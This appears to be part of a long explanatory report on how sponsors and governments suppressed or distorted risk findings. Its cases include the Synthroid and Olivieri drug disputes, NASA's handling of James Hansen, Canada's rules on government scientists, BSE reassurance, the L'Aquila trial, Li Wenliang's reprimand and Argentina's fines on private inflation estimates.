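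Each side accuses the other of having a stake. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes the accusations as a "coordinated campaign" backed by Rockefeller money. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies. ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, to review the study. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, she disclosed the payment and criticised the selection as "not objective or consistent across document types". Swarup cited her review as written at ExxonMobil's request but did not mention that the company had paid for it. Most of the documents are public, so readers can repeat the count without relying much on either side.

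### A contract that gave the sponsor a veto

A contract let Boots, a British drug company, block publication of a study, so it did not need to fund doubt about the findings. In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid hormone Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at UCSF who had previously reported favourable findings about the drug. Flint wanted proof that Synthroid worked better than cheaper versions. Flint, which Boots later bought, paid $250,000 for the study under a contract that barred the researchers from publishing the results without the company's permission.

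Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997), in *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*, gave 22 women with underactive thyroids each of four levothyroxine products in random order, without the main investigators knowing which was which. By the end of 1990 they had found the four equivalent. They estimated that switching from Synthroid to cheaper products could save Americans $356 million a year, according to The Pharma Letter's *Generic and branded thyroid drugs equal*.

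Boots spent the next few years attacking the study. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, reconstructed the dispute from university memos in a 1997 editorial. He reported that UCSF examined the complaints and found that the researchers had worked rigorously and complied fully with the contract. There had been minor deviations, but Boots had known about them. Leslie Benet, a UCSF department chair, called the company's representatives "deceptive and self-serving", and university memos described its dealings with Dong as harassment meant to stop publication.

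*JAMA* accepted the paper and planned to print it in January 1995. Boots, the study's sponsor, threatened to enforce the contract, and the university's lawyers told the researchers that they would have to defend themselves in court. Dong withdrew the paper. Boots employees then published their own analysis of her data in another journal. It was the only version of the results in print, and it concluded that the study had failed to show the drugs were equivalent.

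*The Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in 1996, after Boots had sold its drug business to Knoll. A former US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, negotiated the paper's release, according to Pink Sheet's *Synthroid Dong Study "Lessons Learned"* (1997). *JAMA* published it in April 1997, more than six years after the researchers had their results.

UCSF had vouched for the science, but that didn't help Dong once she faced a lawsuit. The university left her to bear all the risk of publishing, though patients and insurers would have benefited. At $356 million a year, the 27-month delay in publication could have cost them about $800 million.

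The real loss was probably much smaller, since doctors don't switch drugs just because they read in a journal that they can. *The levothyroxine spectrum* (2005), a review for pharmacists, notes that one expensive brand still held most of the market after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rated several products as equivalent.

Specialists still disagree about how freely patients can switch between thyroxine products. The dose has to be precise, but the AACE, TES, and ATA's *Joint Position Statement on the Use and Interchangeability of Thyroxine Products* reports that the FDA had concluded by 1997 that no company, including Synthroid's maker, had shown its product to have consistent potency and stability. This limits what Dong's study can prove, because four products that were equivalent in one trial may not stay equivalent if their potency varies between batches.

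### A threat to sue

Nancy Olivieri's findings, unlike Dong's, were a warning that patients were in danger. Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, treated patients with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. They need regular transfusions, which gradually load the body with iron that can damage the heart and liver. The standard drug for removing the iron had to drip under the skin for many hours, several days a week. Deferiprone was a pill, so it promised patients a much easier life.

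The Canadian company Apotex began supporting Olivieri's trials of deferiprone in 1993. The contract for the main trial barred the researchers from disclosing results without the company's consent during the trial and for at least a year afterwards. By 1996 Olivieri believed that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, but Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. In May 1996, within days of receiving her revised consent forms, Apotex ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

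She told the patients anyway. Early the next year she identified what she thought was a second danger, liver scarring, and Apotex sent more legal warnings. She published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998, more than two years after the company ended the trials. Some of that delay was the normal time needed to write and review a paper.

Olivieri's university and hospital did not protect her well. The University of Toronto was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex at the time, and the university's president lobbied the Canadian government for the company over drug patents. The hospital commissioned a review that criticised her handling of the liver risk, and in January 1999 removed her as head of her clinical programme. It restored her authority within weeks, after leading blood specialists from abroad intervened.

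Later inquiries supported Olivieri. *The Olivieri Report* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2001), commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, concluded that Apotex should not have tried to stop her from warning patients and that the hospital and university had failed to support her effectively. It also found that the hospital's review had relied on incorrect testimony against her. Ontario's medical regulator cleared her of misconduct the same year.

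None of this settled whether deferiprone was a bad drug. In the 1998 paper, Olivieri and colleagues reported that scarring had worsened in 5 of 14 patients on deferiprone and in none of 12 on the standard drug. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. But the study had not assigned patients to the drugs at random, and critics pointed out that some had hepatitis C, which scars the liver by itself. In 2002 Wanless and colleagues examined biopsies from 56 patients and found no sign that deferiprone made scarring worse. Other researchers later found that it removed iron from the heart better than the standard drug did.

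European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999. The FDA didn't approve it until 2011, and then only for patients whose existing treatment wasn't working well enough. It required a prominent warning that the drug can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Olivieri has continued to argue that the drug is less effective and more toxic than its supporters claim.

She may have been partly wrong about the drug's effect on the liver and still right to speak, because she had reasonable grounds to think her patients were at risk. If researchers could warn only of dangers that later studies were certain to confirm, they could hardly ever warn in time. Apotex was free to publish its own reading of the data and let doctors compare the two, but it tried to keep them from hearing hers by threatening to sue.

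### The cases nobody hears about

These cases became famous partly because someone resisted or because courts and reporters obtained the papers. A researcher who signs a contract like Dong's, gets an unwelcome result and quietly moves on to another project leaves almost no record, so the known cases probably understate how often companies suppress results.

Well-known scandals may make suppressed warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a sponsor blocks ten studies, two with real warnings and eight with serious mistakes. The two are likely to become scandals once other researchers confirm the danger, but few people would write about the other eight because blocking them looks like ordinary quality control. Someone who knew only the scandals would conclude that blocked studies are nearly always right, even though eight of these ten were wrong.

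The surviving papers have a similar bias. Lawyers and journalists look for the most damaging memos in a file and give less attention to those that show a manager taking a warning seriously. This matters less for the Exxon study, which counted reassuring documents as well as embarrassing ones, but its 32 internal papers are still only those that somebody chose to release.

Barnes and Bero come closest to avoiding the problem because they looked for every review of passive smoking, whatever it concluded. Their result is therefore better evidence of a general pattern than any single scandal. But they could count only published reviews, so the 106 they found would not include any that a sponsor had blocked.

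## How did governments control what scientists said about danger?

Governments employ many of the scientists who study public dangers. They can choose which scientists talk to reporters, and they can rewrite the scientists' press releases or speak in their place. Like companies, governments may want to hide findings that embarrass them or cost money. They can also argue, as companies rarely can, that releasing the findings might cause a panic that harms people.

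### NASA's press office and James Hansen

In 2005 James Hansen ran the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a NASA climate laboratory in New York. On December 6 he told a scientific conference that two to three degrees of warming could raise sea levels by 25 metres, adding that the views were his own, not NASA's. The same day his institute posted data suggesting that 2005 would be the warmest year in a century, and within ten days the figures were on national television.

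At the request of 14 US senators, NASA's internal watchdog later investigated what happened next, interviewing 59 witnesses and searching six computers for the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008). On December 15 David Mould and Dean Acosta, the political appointees who ran the press office at NASA headquarters, called the institute's press coordinator and said that headquarters now had to approve every interview and every posting on the institute's website. Senior officials would also have a "right of first refusal", which let them take an interview in place of the scientist the reporter had asked for. Mould said he was "tired of Jim Hansen trying to run an independent press operation".

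Headquarters had used this right against Hansen a week earlier, when a National Public Radio programme asked to interview him. George Deutsch, a 24-year-old press officer, offered the producers Hansen's superiors instead. The producers would accept only Hansen, so NASA declined the request. Another press officer warned Hansen's institute of "dire consequences" if he took part.

When the refusal became a scandal, Mould and Acosta suggested that Deutsch had acted alone. Deutsch said under oath that Acosta had told him what to do, and his emails from the time supported his account. The press chief at Goddard Space Flight Center, which oversees Hansen's institute, had also emailed the new instructions about Hansen to Mould and Acosta. Both denied receiving the email. Investigators found it on Acosta's hard drive, along with evidence that he, or someone using his equipment, had forwarded it to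 a colleague for advice.

Hansen was too well known to silence. He gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, including one to National Public Radio. He suspected that cuts to NASA's earth science budget were a form of suppression, but the investigators found no credible evidence of this. His institute's spending rose from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006.

The press office probably did more damage through its control of press releases, since most NASA scientists couldn't get on television without one. In 2005 a scientist at Goddard drafted a release saying that the Antarctic ozone hole was larger than the year before and the fifth largest on record. A political appointee responded to the draft by asking, "Can't we say something positive", and headquarters changed the opening to say that the hole was "smaller than in previous years". The investigators accepted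 that this was technically correct, but reporters then asked the scientist why the hole was shrinking.

In another case, a Goddard scientist who expected trouble from headquarters toned down a release about shrinking Arctic sea ice before submitting it. According to the scientist, Deutsch still added phrases such as "it could grow back thicker". A senior NASA scientist helped remove the additions, but by then NASA had missed its deadline. It published the findings only as a web feature, which journalists were less likely to notice.

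The office also delayed publicity. In October 2004 NASA was preparing a press conference about a new satellite that measured air pollution. Three people who were on a conference call about it told the investigators that Glenn Mahone, Mould's predecessor, had postponed the event until after the presidential election. He let a Dutch partner go ahead with publicity because American media were unlikely to cover it.

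NASA's climate-related press releases fell by 75%, from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while its press releases on all subjects fell by only 7%, from 734 to 681. The investigators couldn't show that the press office had deliberately caused the drop, partly because the office had kept poor records of when drafts arrived and who changed them.

The investigators concluded that politics had more likely than not caused at least some of the changes. Mould and Acosta said they were fixing bad writing, and Mould thought scientists treated a press release as a "mini science paper". He had a point in some cases. One career press officer said scientists sometimes exaggerated to promote their programmes, and some of the disputed edits came from other scientists at headquarters. But all 15 press officers the investigators interviewed who had worked on climate news said the office treated it differently from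 other subjects, which bad writing would not explain.

Investigators found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had ordered the press office to play down climate change. That finding is weakened by the White House science office's failure to answer their requests for further interviews. In 2003, after consulting White House staff, the press office had cancelled a release about research suggesting that leaks of hydrogen fuel could damage the ozone layer. The president was promoting hydrogen cars at the time. A press officer recalled Mahone saying on a call that he wouldn't contradict the president's position. Mahone didn't remember the events but said they "could have happened".

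NASA didn't interfere with the research. In a separate audit, none of 287 NASA authors reported suppression of their technical work. As at Exxon, scientists could share their findings with each other, but the organisation changed what reached the public. NASA rewrote its media rules within about two months of *The New York Times* reporting Hansen's complaint.

### Canada's media rules

In Canada the restrictions were official policy. From November 2007 the environment ministry, Environment Canada, required its communications staff to coordinate every interview with a scientist. Scientists could no longer take reporters' calls directly. They had to refer them to the media office and wait, often for days, while managers decided who should answer. A press officer might then listen in on the interview. Several other departments adopted the same model. Kristi Miller, a government biologist, published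 her research on salmon in the journal *Science* but could not discuss it in public.

A union that represents government scientists, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), tried to find out how common such cases were. In June 2013 a polling firm sent an online survey to 15,398 of its members, and 4,069 replied. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) gives these results:

| What the scientists reported | Share |
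|---|---|
| They were not allowed to speak to the media "freely and without constraints" about their work | 90% |
| They could not publicly share concerns about a harmful decision without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% |
| Managers or press staff had stopped them answering a question from the public or media in the past five years | 37% |
| Someone had often or sometimes asked them to omit or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |

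The 90% figure attracted attention but is the least informative of the four. Anyone who needs permission to give an interview is constrained, so nearly everyone covered by the media rules should have reported constraints. Many scientists also accepted some constraints. When asked how the government should share its findings, 61% favoured some restrictions in certain cases, such as national security.

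The second figure measures a chilling effect, since it describes what scientists expected to happen if they spoke. Many of them may never have tested that expectation. The last two figures are better evidence of actual interference because they describe experience. The 24% includes requests from businesses, advocacy groups and other departments, and the figure for managers and political staff alone was 19%. But a further 19% said that someone had "rarely" asked them to alter information, so it had happened to them at least once.

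PIPSC gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample, and the respondents were the 26% who chose to answer a survey from their own union. Scientists with a grievance were probably keener to reply. Frightened scientists may have been less keen, which would push the results the other way.

The 37% figure could be far off because most of the members surveyed didn't respond. If all 4,069 respondents answered the question about being stopped from speaking, 37% is about 1,500 people. The true share among all members surveyed would then be 10% if none of the 11,329 who didn't respond had been stopped from speaking, and 83% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone isn't enough to tell where the true share falls between them. Even the lowest estimate, 1,500 scientists, is far more than the few whose cases were in the news.

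Suzanne Legault, Canada's information commissioner, provided better evidence that the fear was real. She investigated how five scientific institutions had behaved from 2002 to 2014, and the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes* summarise her findings. The written media policies were consistent with openness, but the institutions were not applying them in a way that met the public's need for information. She also observed fear among the public servants who took part, and called it consistent with the "chill" in the union's survey. Her investigation could not confirm the survey's percentages, but she had less obvious reason than the union to exaggerate because the government she was criticising had appointed her, as the National Observer noted.

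The written policies alone would not have revealed the problem. One scientist told PIPSC that managers gave instructions about delayed climate data "off the record" because the public could have requested an email under the access-to-information law. NASA's press office had also given most of its instructions orally.

Legault finished her investigation in February 2018, after almost five years. By then, voters had removed Stephen Harper's government, which had introduced the rules, and the next government had told scientists they could speak.

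### Reassurance about British beef

British officials had to speak about mad cow disease before anyone knew whether it could infect people. The disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Vets confirmed the first cases in 1986, and it spread through cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. Scientists at first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that is not known to infect people.

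The government told the public for years that beef was safe, then announced on March 20, 1996 that BSE had probably infected people. By the time a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were dying of the human form of the disease.

Phillips and his colleagues concluded in the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) that the government believed the risk to people was remote and did not lie about it. The government was also "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake.

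In 1987 an agriculture ministry official warned a junior minister that publicity about BSE could alarm other countries and lead them to ban British cattle, semen and embryos. The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE* reports that the official advised acknowledging the disease but doing little more than making sure that publicity was "not unduly alarmist". According to The Independent, Phillips criticised the ministry for concealing BSE during the first six months after its discovery, but said there was no concealment after that.

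The later statements misled people mainly by leaving out a condition. As a precaution, the government had banned from human food the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, so "beef is safe" meant that beef was safe if slaughterhouses removed those parts properly. Officials often left out this condition, and the BSE Inquiry found that people took their statements to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all.

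The government's reassurances about BSE also weakened its safety measures. It did not tell the people responsible for enforcing the offal ban that human lives might depend on it. The BSE Inquiry found that many people believed BSE was no threat to human life, and that this affected how rigorously they carried out the measures.

By September 1994, new research had made it much more plausible that people could catch mad cow disease. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* recounts that at least some of the officials responsible for public statements knew people might have eaten infected meat before the precautions began. They kept saying beef was safe. One witness described this as "leaning into the wind", meaning that officials overstated the safety of beef to balance alarming newspaper stories.

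Officials who sincerely thought the risk was tiny in 1990 were honest when they said so, but any who repeated that reassurance after changing their minds were distorting the risk.

Money may explain less of this than the 1987 memo suggests. The inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and the reassurance eventually hurt farmers too. More than 170,000 cattle died of the disease or were destroyed because of it, the government ordered the slaughter of many more as a precaution, and the public stopped trusting official statements about risk.

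### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila since October 2008. On March 31, 2009, the national Civil Protection Department gathered its expert advisers, the Major Risks Commission, for a meeting there. The day before, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the planned meeting in a tapped phone call as a "media expedient", according to Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*.

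In an interview before the experts met, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, presented the tremors as a discharge of energy, which implied that they were making a large earthquake less likely. This is wrong because each additional point of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take around a thousand magnitude 4.3 tremors to release the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

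Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter, arguing that false reassurance had persuaded some victims to stay indoors. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and gave De Bernardinis a two-year suspended sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on November 20, 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

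Italy prosecuted seven people for negligently playing down the risk of an earthquake, not for failing to know its date. None of them went to prison, and the six experts among them ended up with no conviction. Many people still remember the case as the one in which Italy jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Mackinnon (2014), reporting on the appeal for the news agency AFP, opened with the phrase "failing to predict" but went on to give the actual charge.

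The legal meaning of "prediction" may have added to the confusion. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* explains that in Italian civil protection law, the word means identifying the causes of disasters and the places at risk. The commission had a duty to do this, so a court could fault the experts' "prediction" without expecting them to forecast an earthquake.

Scientists still had good reason to object to the first verdict. De Bernardinis, an official, made the "discharge of energy" remark. Mirtesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* quotes a defence lawyer who told the appeal court that the minutes of the meeting contained the opposite of reassurance. Lawyers also argued that the experts' job was to advise officials, and that officials were responsible for informing the public. If courts punish advisers for what an official says before hearing their advice,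 experts may refuse to advise or warn of disaster every time. Lucy Jones, a risk adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that clearing the scientists while convicting the official seemed to her "an appropriate criminal outcome".

The prosecution also had trouble deciding who had misled whom. Science in the net complains that the prosecutor argued both that Bertolaso had arranged the meeting only to calm people down and that De Bernardinis had sincerely relied on the scientists. The first claim implies that the meeting's message was fixed in advance and the scientists were to some extent Bertolaso's dupes, while the second makes De Bernardinis the scientists' victim.

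Courts have since disagreed about how much harm the reassurance did. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* reports that a judge in one civil case ordered the government to compensate victims' families over De Bernardinis's statements. In another case, judges blamed seven students for their own deaths, citing their "incautious conduct", and ordered the families to pay nearly €14,000 in legal costs. The two rulings may be consistent, because the reassurance could only have caused the deaths of people who heard it, believed it and would otherwise have left. Still, the victims' lack of caution is an odd reason to excuse an official who told people they were safe.

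### Li Wenliang and the Wuhan police

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a chat group of fellow doctors that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS. SARS is a dangerous lung disease that caused an epidemic in 2003. The patients actually had a new disease, later called Covid-19, caused by a related virus.

On January 3, 2020, the police summoned Li and had him sign a reprimand. According to a translation by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, they accused him of an illegal act that "seriously disrupts social order" and threatened to punish him if he continued. Li answered "Yes" to a question on the form about whether he could stop, and added his fingerprint. The authorities also reprimanded other doctors for raising the alarm. The government locked down the city twenty days after Li signed the reprimand.

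Li caught the virus and died on February 7. His death caused widespread grief and anger. The same day, the National Supervisory Commission, a central anti-corruption body, decided to send investigators to Wuhan. On March 19 the investigators reported that the police had issued an "inappropriate reprimand" and followed irregular procedures, according to Caixin Global's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor Inappropriate, Investigator Says* (2020). The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to Li's family. Taiwan News reported that a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition.

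The investigators reversed the official judgment of Li but blamed only one neighbourhood police station. They said that he had made a positive contribution to controlling the epidemic, as China Daily's *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate* reported. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) points out that their published account consisted almost entirely of events that people already knew about. The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* (2020) accused the Communist Party of using the local police as scapegoats while claiming Li as one of its own. The reprimand fits a wider policy better than one station's mistake, since the police had disciplined other doctors too. But the evidence the investigators published doesn't show who, if anyone, gave the station its orders.

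The apology came eleven weeks after the reprimand, too late to help Li's colleagues protect themselves. It may have reassured some doctors that they could speak up next time, but others will have noticed that the authorities changed their minds only after Li had died and the public was furious.

### Embarrassment, money and panic

At NASA the most likely motive was to avoid embarrassing the administration, since news that the ozone hole was the fifth largest on record would not have caused panic. The same motive probably explains much of what happened in Canada, although some scientists in the union's survey blamed pressure from industry. In Britain the 1987 memo shows concern about exports, and the later statements reflect a fear that the public would overreact. At L'Aquila officials wanted to calm residents after months of tremors.

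These motives are hard to separate because officials can give one to cover another. Preventing panic sounds better than protecting exports or sparing a minister embarrassment, so officials would be expected to give that reason whichever motive they had. The official who wrote the BSE memo used the language of alarm to describe a trade problem, since the people who might become alarmed were foreign governments that could ban British cattle. The phrase "social order" is even vaguer, and could refer to police fears of crowds rushing to Wuhan's hospitals or local leaders' fears of looking incompetent.

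The motive for secrecy affects whether that secrecy could benefit the people kept uninformed. Hiding a finding to save a government from embarrassment does not benefit the public. Hiding a food risk to protect exports helps farmers, at least for a while, but leaves consumers exposed to the risk. Withholding information to prevent panic could help the public, but only if people would otherwise panic and the panic would hurt them more than the danger itself.

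### Should one office speak for everyone in an emergency?

The best case for central control is that early reports are often wrong and people need to know what to do. If one official tells a town to evacuate and another tells it to stay put, some residents will do nothing and others will take the wrong advice. A central office can collect reports from many places and check them before making a statement. Li's message did contain an error, and many false alarms would spread if a government let every such message circulate unchecked.

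False alarms do harm even when the scientists are right about the odds. Suppose a series of small tremors raises the chance of a major earthquake in the next week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official who orders an evacuation will disrupt thousands of lives unnecessarily 999 times out of 1,000, and after two or three false alarms few people will leave. The well-known cases are also a biased sample, as they are with suppressed studies, because nobody holds an inquiry when an official tells people not to worry and no disaster follows.

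But the official in this example can say that the risk has risen a hundredfold and is still small, without ordering an evacuation or giving false reassurance. Residents of an old stone house might then decide to sleep elsewhere for a few nights, while those in a modern building stay at home. De Bernardinis's remark took that choice away from anyone who believed it.

The L'Aquila case supports a limited form of central control. The public would have been better off if De Bernardinis had waited for the experts to meet and then reported what they said. But the problem came from the official spokesman himself, so a rule giving him sole authority to speak would have made it worse unless the experts were free to correct him.

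The Wuhan case gives little support for stricter control. Li was warning doctors, who needed to protect themselves and were unlikely to panic. He got the name of the disease wrong, but much the same precautions work against both viruses, so the authorities could have corrected the name and let the warning stand.

Central approval can also be slow when speed matters. One Canadian scientist described to PIPSC what might happen if an undersea earthquake threatened the coast with a tidal wave. Reporters would call the government's expert, who would have to ask the media office for permission to speak. The reporters would then call someone else, who would probably know less.

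Most of the control in these cases was unrelated to emergencies. NASA's press office edited routine research news, and the Canadian rules covered salmon biologists. BSE was urgent at times, but officials kept reassuring the public for almost a decade. A few hours of silence while officials check a report is much easier to defend than years of officials repeating the same statement while they see the evidence change.

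Even honest officials need someone who can contradict them. Most officials who reassured the British public about beef believed what they said, at least at first, so firing the liars would not have solved the problem. When officials had to announce in 1996 that they had been wrong, they needed the public to trust their new advice about what was safe to eat, but many people no longer did.

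## What happened when governments punished firms for unwelcome assessments?

A government can require its own scientists to clear interviews with a press office, but private firms can publish without permission, so a government that wants to silence them has to use other powers. Argentina's government fined consultancies that published their own estimates of inflation. In the United States, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) accused the government of suing it as punishment for downgrading the national debt, but retaliation was much harder to show in that case.

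### Argentina's fines

Annual inflation in Argentina rose above 12% in 2006 and became a political embarrassment. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that officials tried to find out which shops the national statistics office, INDEC, was sampling. In January 2007 the government took control of INDEC and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation, as measured by surveys, reached 30%. Many businesses and journalists turned to private consultancies for better figures.

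In February 2011, eight months before an election, Argentina's commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, wrote to more than half a dozen consultancies, giving them 48 hours to explain their methods for estimating inflation or face fines, according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*. The statistics agency, INDEC, put annual inflation at 10% at the time, while most outside estimates ranged from 20% to 30%. INDEC also reviewed the answers from the consultancies, which had disputed its figures.

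Argentina's government fined Finsoport and Estudio Bein first, in March, according to Business Recorder's *Argentina fines economists over price data* (2011). Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies* reported that the government had fined eight consultancies by July, including Orlando Ferreres, which put inflation at about 25% when the official figure was 9.7%. Each fine was 500,000 pesos (about $125,000), the legal maximum.

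That law was a fair trade statute from Argentina's military dictatorship. Section 9 bans inaccurate advertising that could mislead people about the price or quality of goods and services. The government argued that wrong inflation estimates misled consumers about prices. It fined other consultancies for allegedly refusing to hand over information. *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013), by Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal, a law firm that defended one of the targets, reports that officials accepted only INDEC's own reports on the consultancies' methods as evidence.

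Moreno's office then sent new notices, and the government signaled through the state news agency that the next penalty could be prison. Graciela Bevacqua, who had once run the official price index, said she would keep publishing unless a judge stopped her, according to Notife's *Moreno pide cárcel para consultores que divulgan su inflación*. Ferreres's firm also said it would defy the government.

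Others gave in, but they are hard to identify. Cavallo (2013) wrote in *Online and Official Price Indexes* that most of the threatened economists had complied, but he did not name them. He also reported that seven provincial governments, which depended heavily on federal money, had announced they would stop publishing their own estimates. In August 2011 the American Statistical Association (2011) complained to the United Nations about the treatment of twelve targets, all of whom had been fined. It withheld their names from the public version because several feared more harassment.

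### Which figures were right?

The government said the private estimates relied on small, unrepresentative samples. This was a reasonable objection, and agreement among the consultancies couldn't answer it. Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a much larger sample. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day.

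He turned these prices into an index much as a statistics office would. For each category of goods, he took the geometric mean of the daily price changes. If one of two brands of milk rose by 10% and the other stayed the same, for example, the category rose by 4.9%. He then combined the categories using the government's weights and compared the result with the official figures for the same categories.

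Online prices in Argentina rose by an average of 20.14% a year, against 8.38% in the official figures. In other countries, the two measures nearly matched. Cavallo found average inflation of 3.00% online and 3.19% in official data in Chile, and 27.43% and 29.38% in Venezuela, where prices were rising much faster. Online prices in Brazil and Colombia also rose at close to the official rate. So a general difference between online and shop prices can't explain the gap in Argentina.

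Cavallo also tested explanations specific to Argentina. He got similar results from a second supermarket, which sold only online and aimed at richer customers, and from a separate index of goods under government price controls. Shops had raised the controlled prices quickly once the controls ended. He then copied the 45-item food basket that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011, its cost had risen by 91% online and by 31% officially. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online cost of the basket jumped, but the official cost hardly moved.

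The official index was still related to real prices, since it sped up and slowed down at about the same times as the online one. Cavallo could reproduce it closely by taking a third of the inflation he observed. He suspected that someone was changing the totals at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw, rather than thousands of individual prices. How it was done is a guess, but the evidence that the official figures were far too low is very strong.

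His index covered food, drink and household goods, which made up a little under half of the official consumer index, so it can't show whether a consultancy's estimate of 22% or 27% was more accurate for the whole economy. But the consultancies were much closer to the truth than the office that was judging them. The office's error also hid a lot of poverty. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of Argentines were poor in early 2011, compared with the official 9.9%.

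Low official inflation figures saved the government money on inflation-linked bonds. Cavallo doubted that this was the main reason officials understated inflation, because the savings were small next to the damage to the economy. He thought they had probably hoped to hide a temporary rise in 2007 and then found it harder each year to admit what they had done.

### Legislators, courts and the IMF

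Argentina's constitution protects members of Congress from legal action over opinions they express in office. From 2011, opposition deputies used this protection to publish the average of the private estimates, which became known as the Congress index. One October they announced inflation of 2% for the month and 25.86% for the year, as Notife's *La inflación Congreso fue de 2% en octubre* reported. They usually published the index the day before INDEC released the official figure, so journalists could compare the two.

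The average also made it harder to tell which consultancy had supplied which number. Readers had some reason to distrust the deputies, who wanted to embarrass the government, but could check the figures at least roughly against Cavallo's index.

By May 2013, federal appeal judges had cancelled the fines in seven cases, according to a law firm's tally. In six, they held that a report on average prices is not advertising, because it does not try to sell the goods it describes. In the seventh, the government had fined a consultancy for withholding information that the consultancy had in fact supplied. The Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeals in three of the cases that October, according to Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari Review of Rulings That Revoked Fines* (2013).

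By then, Finsoport had waited more than two and a half years. The appeal judges did not rule on free speech and didn't need to decide whose inflation figures were right. One Supreme Court judge, Enrique Petracchi, wrote that the accuracy of an estimate was generally irrelevant under section 9. This protected the consultancies better than a ruling that their figures were correct, because it also covered estimates that turned out to be wrong.

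By April 2011, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires its members to supply accurate data, was warning readers of its database that private analysts put Argentine inflation considerably higher than the official figures. In February 2013, its executive board censured Argentina over its inflation and growth figures. The board lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had begun to repair INDEC.

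In 2018 the team behind the Congress index, led by the deputy Marco Lavagna, switched from averaging private estimates to using INDEC's data, according to El Cronista's *El IPC Congreso dejará de medir la inflación*. Lavagna later became head of INDEC. He resigned in 2026, more than ten years after the fines, when President Javier Milei's government shelved an updated price index that was ready for use. El Cronista's *Llevar a foja cero los cambios en el IPC* reported that the government said it expected inflation to keep falling and did not want a change of method to let opponents call the lower figures manipulated.

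### Standard & Poor's and the downgrade

S&P sells ratings of how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In August 2011 it cut its rating of US government debt from AAA, the highest grade, to AA+. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion. The department alleged that before the 2008 financial crisis the company had knowingly given high ratings to risky investments built from home loans, to win fees from the banks that sold them.

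S&P called the lawsuit retaliation. Its lawyer, John Keker, argued that S&P was the only agency to have downgraded the United States and the only one sued, though at least one other had given the same mortgage ratings, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *S&P labels suit U.S. retaliation* (2013). Harold McGraw, the head of S&P's parent company, swore that Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, phoned him in 2011 and criticised the downgrade as unpatriotic. Geithner's spokeswoman told reporters that he had neither threatened S&P nor done anything to prompt retaliation, according to TheBlaze's *New Court Documents Allege Tim Geithner Said Some Pretty Ominous Things* (2014).

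Mortgage Professional America's *A federal judge has given Standard & Poor's a weapon* reported that a judge took the claim seriously enough to order the government to hand over relevant documents. The order let S&P look for proof, but it did not mean that the judge believed the accusation.

The government had grounds for the lawsuit that did not depend on the downgrade. The Department of Justice (2013) said it began investigating in November 2009, 21 months before S&P cut the rating. That date comes from the department itself, which was accused of retaliation. But two states had also sued S&P over similar ratings before the downgrade, Connecticut in March 2010 and Mississippi in May 2011.

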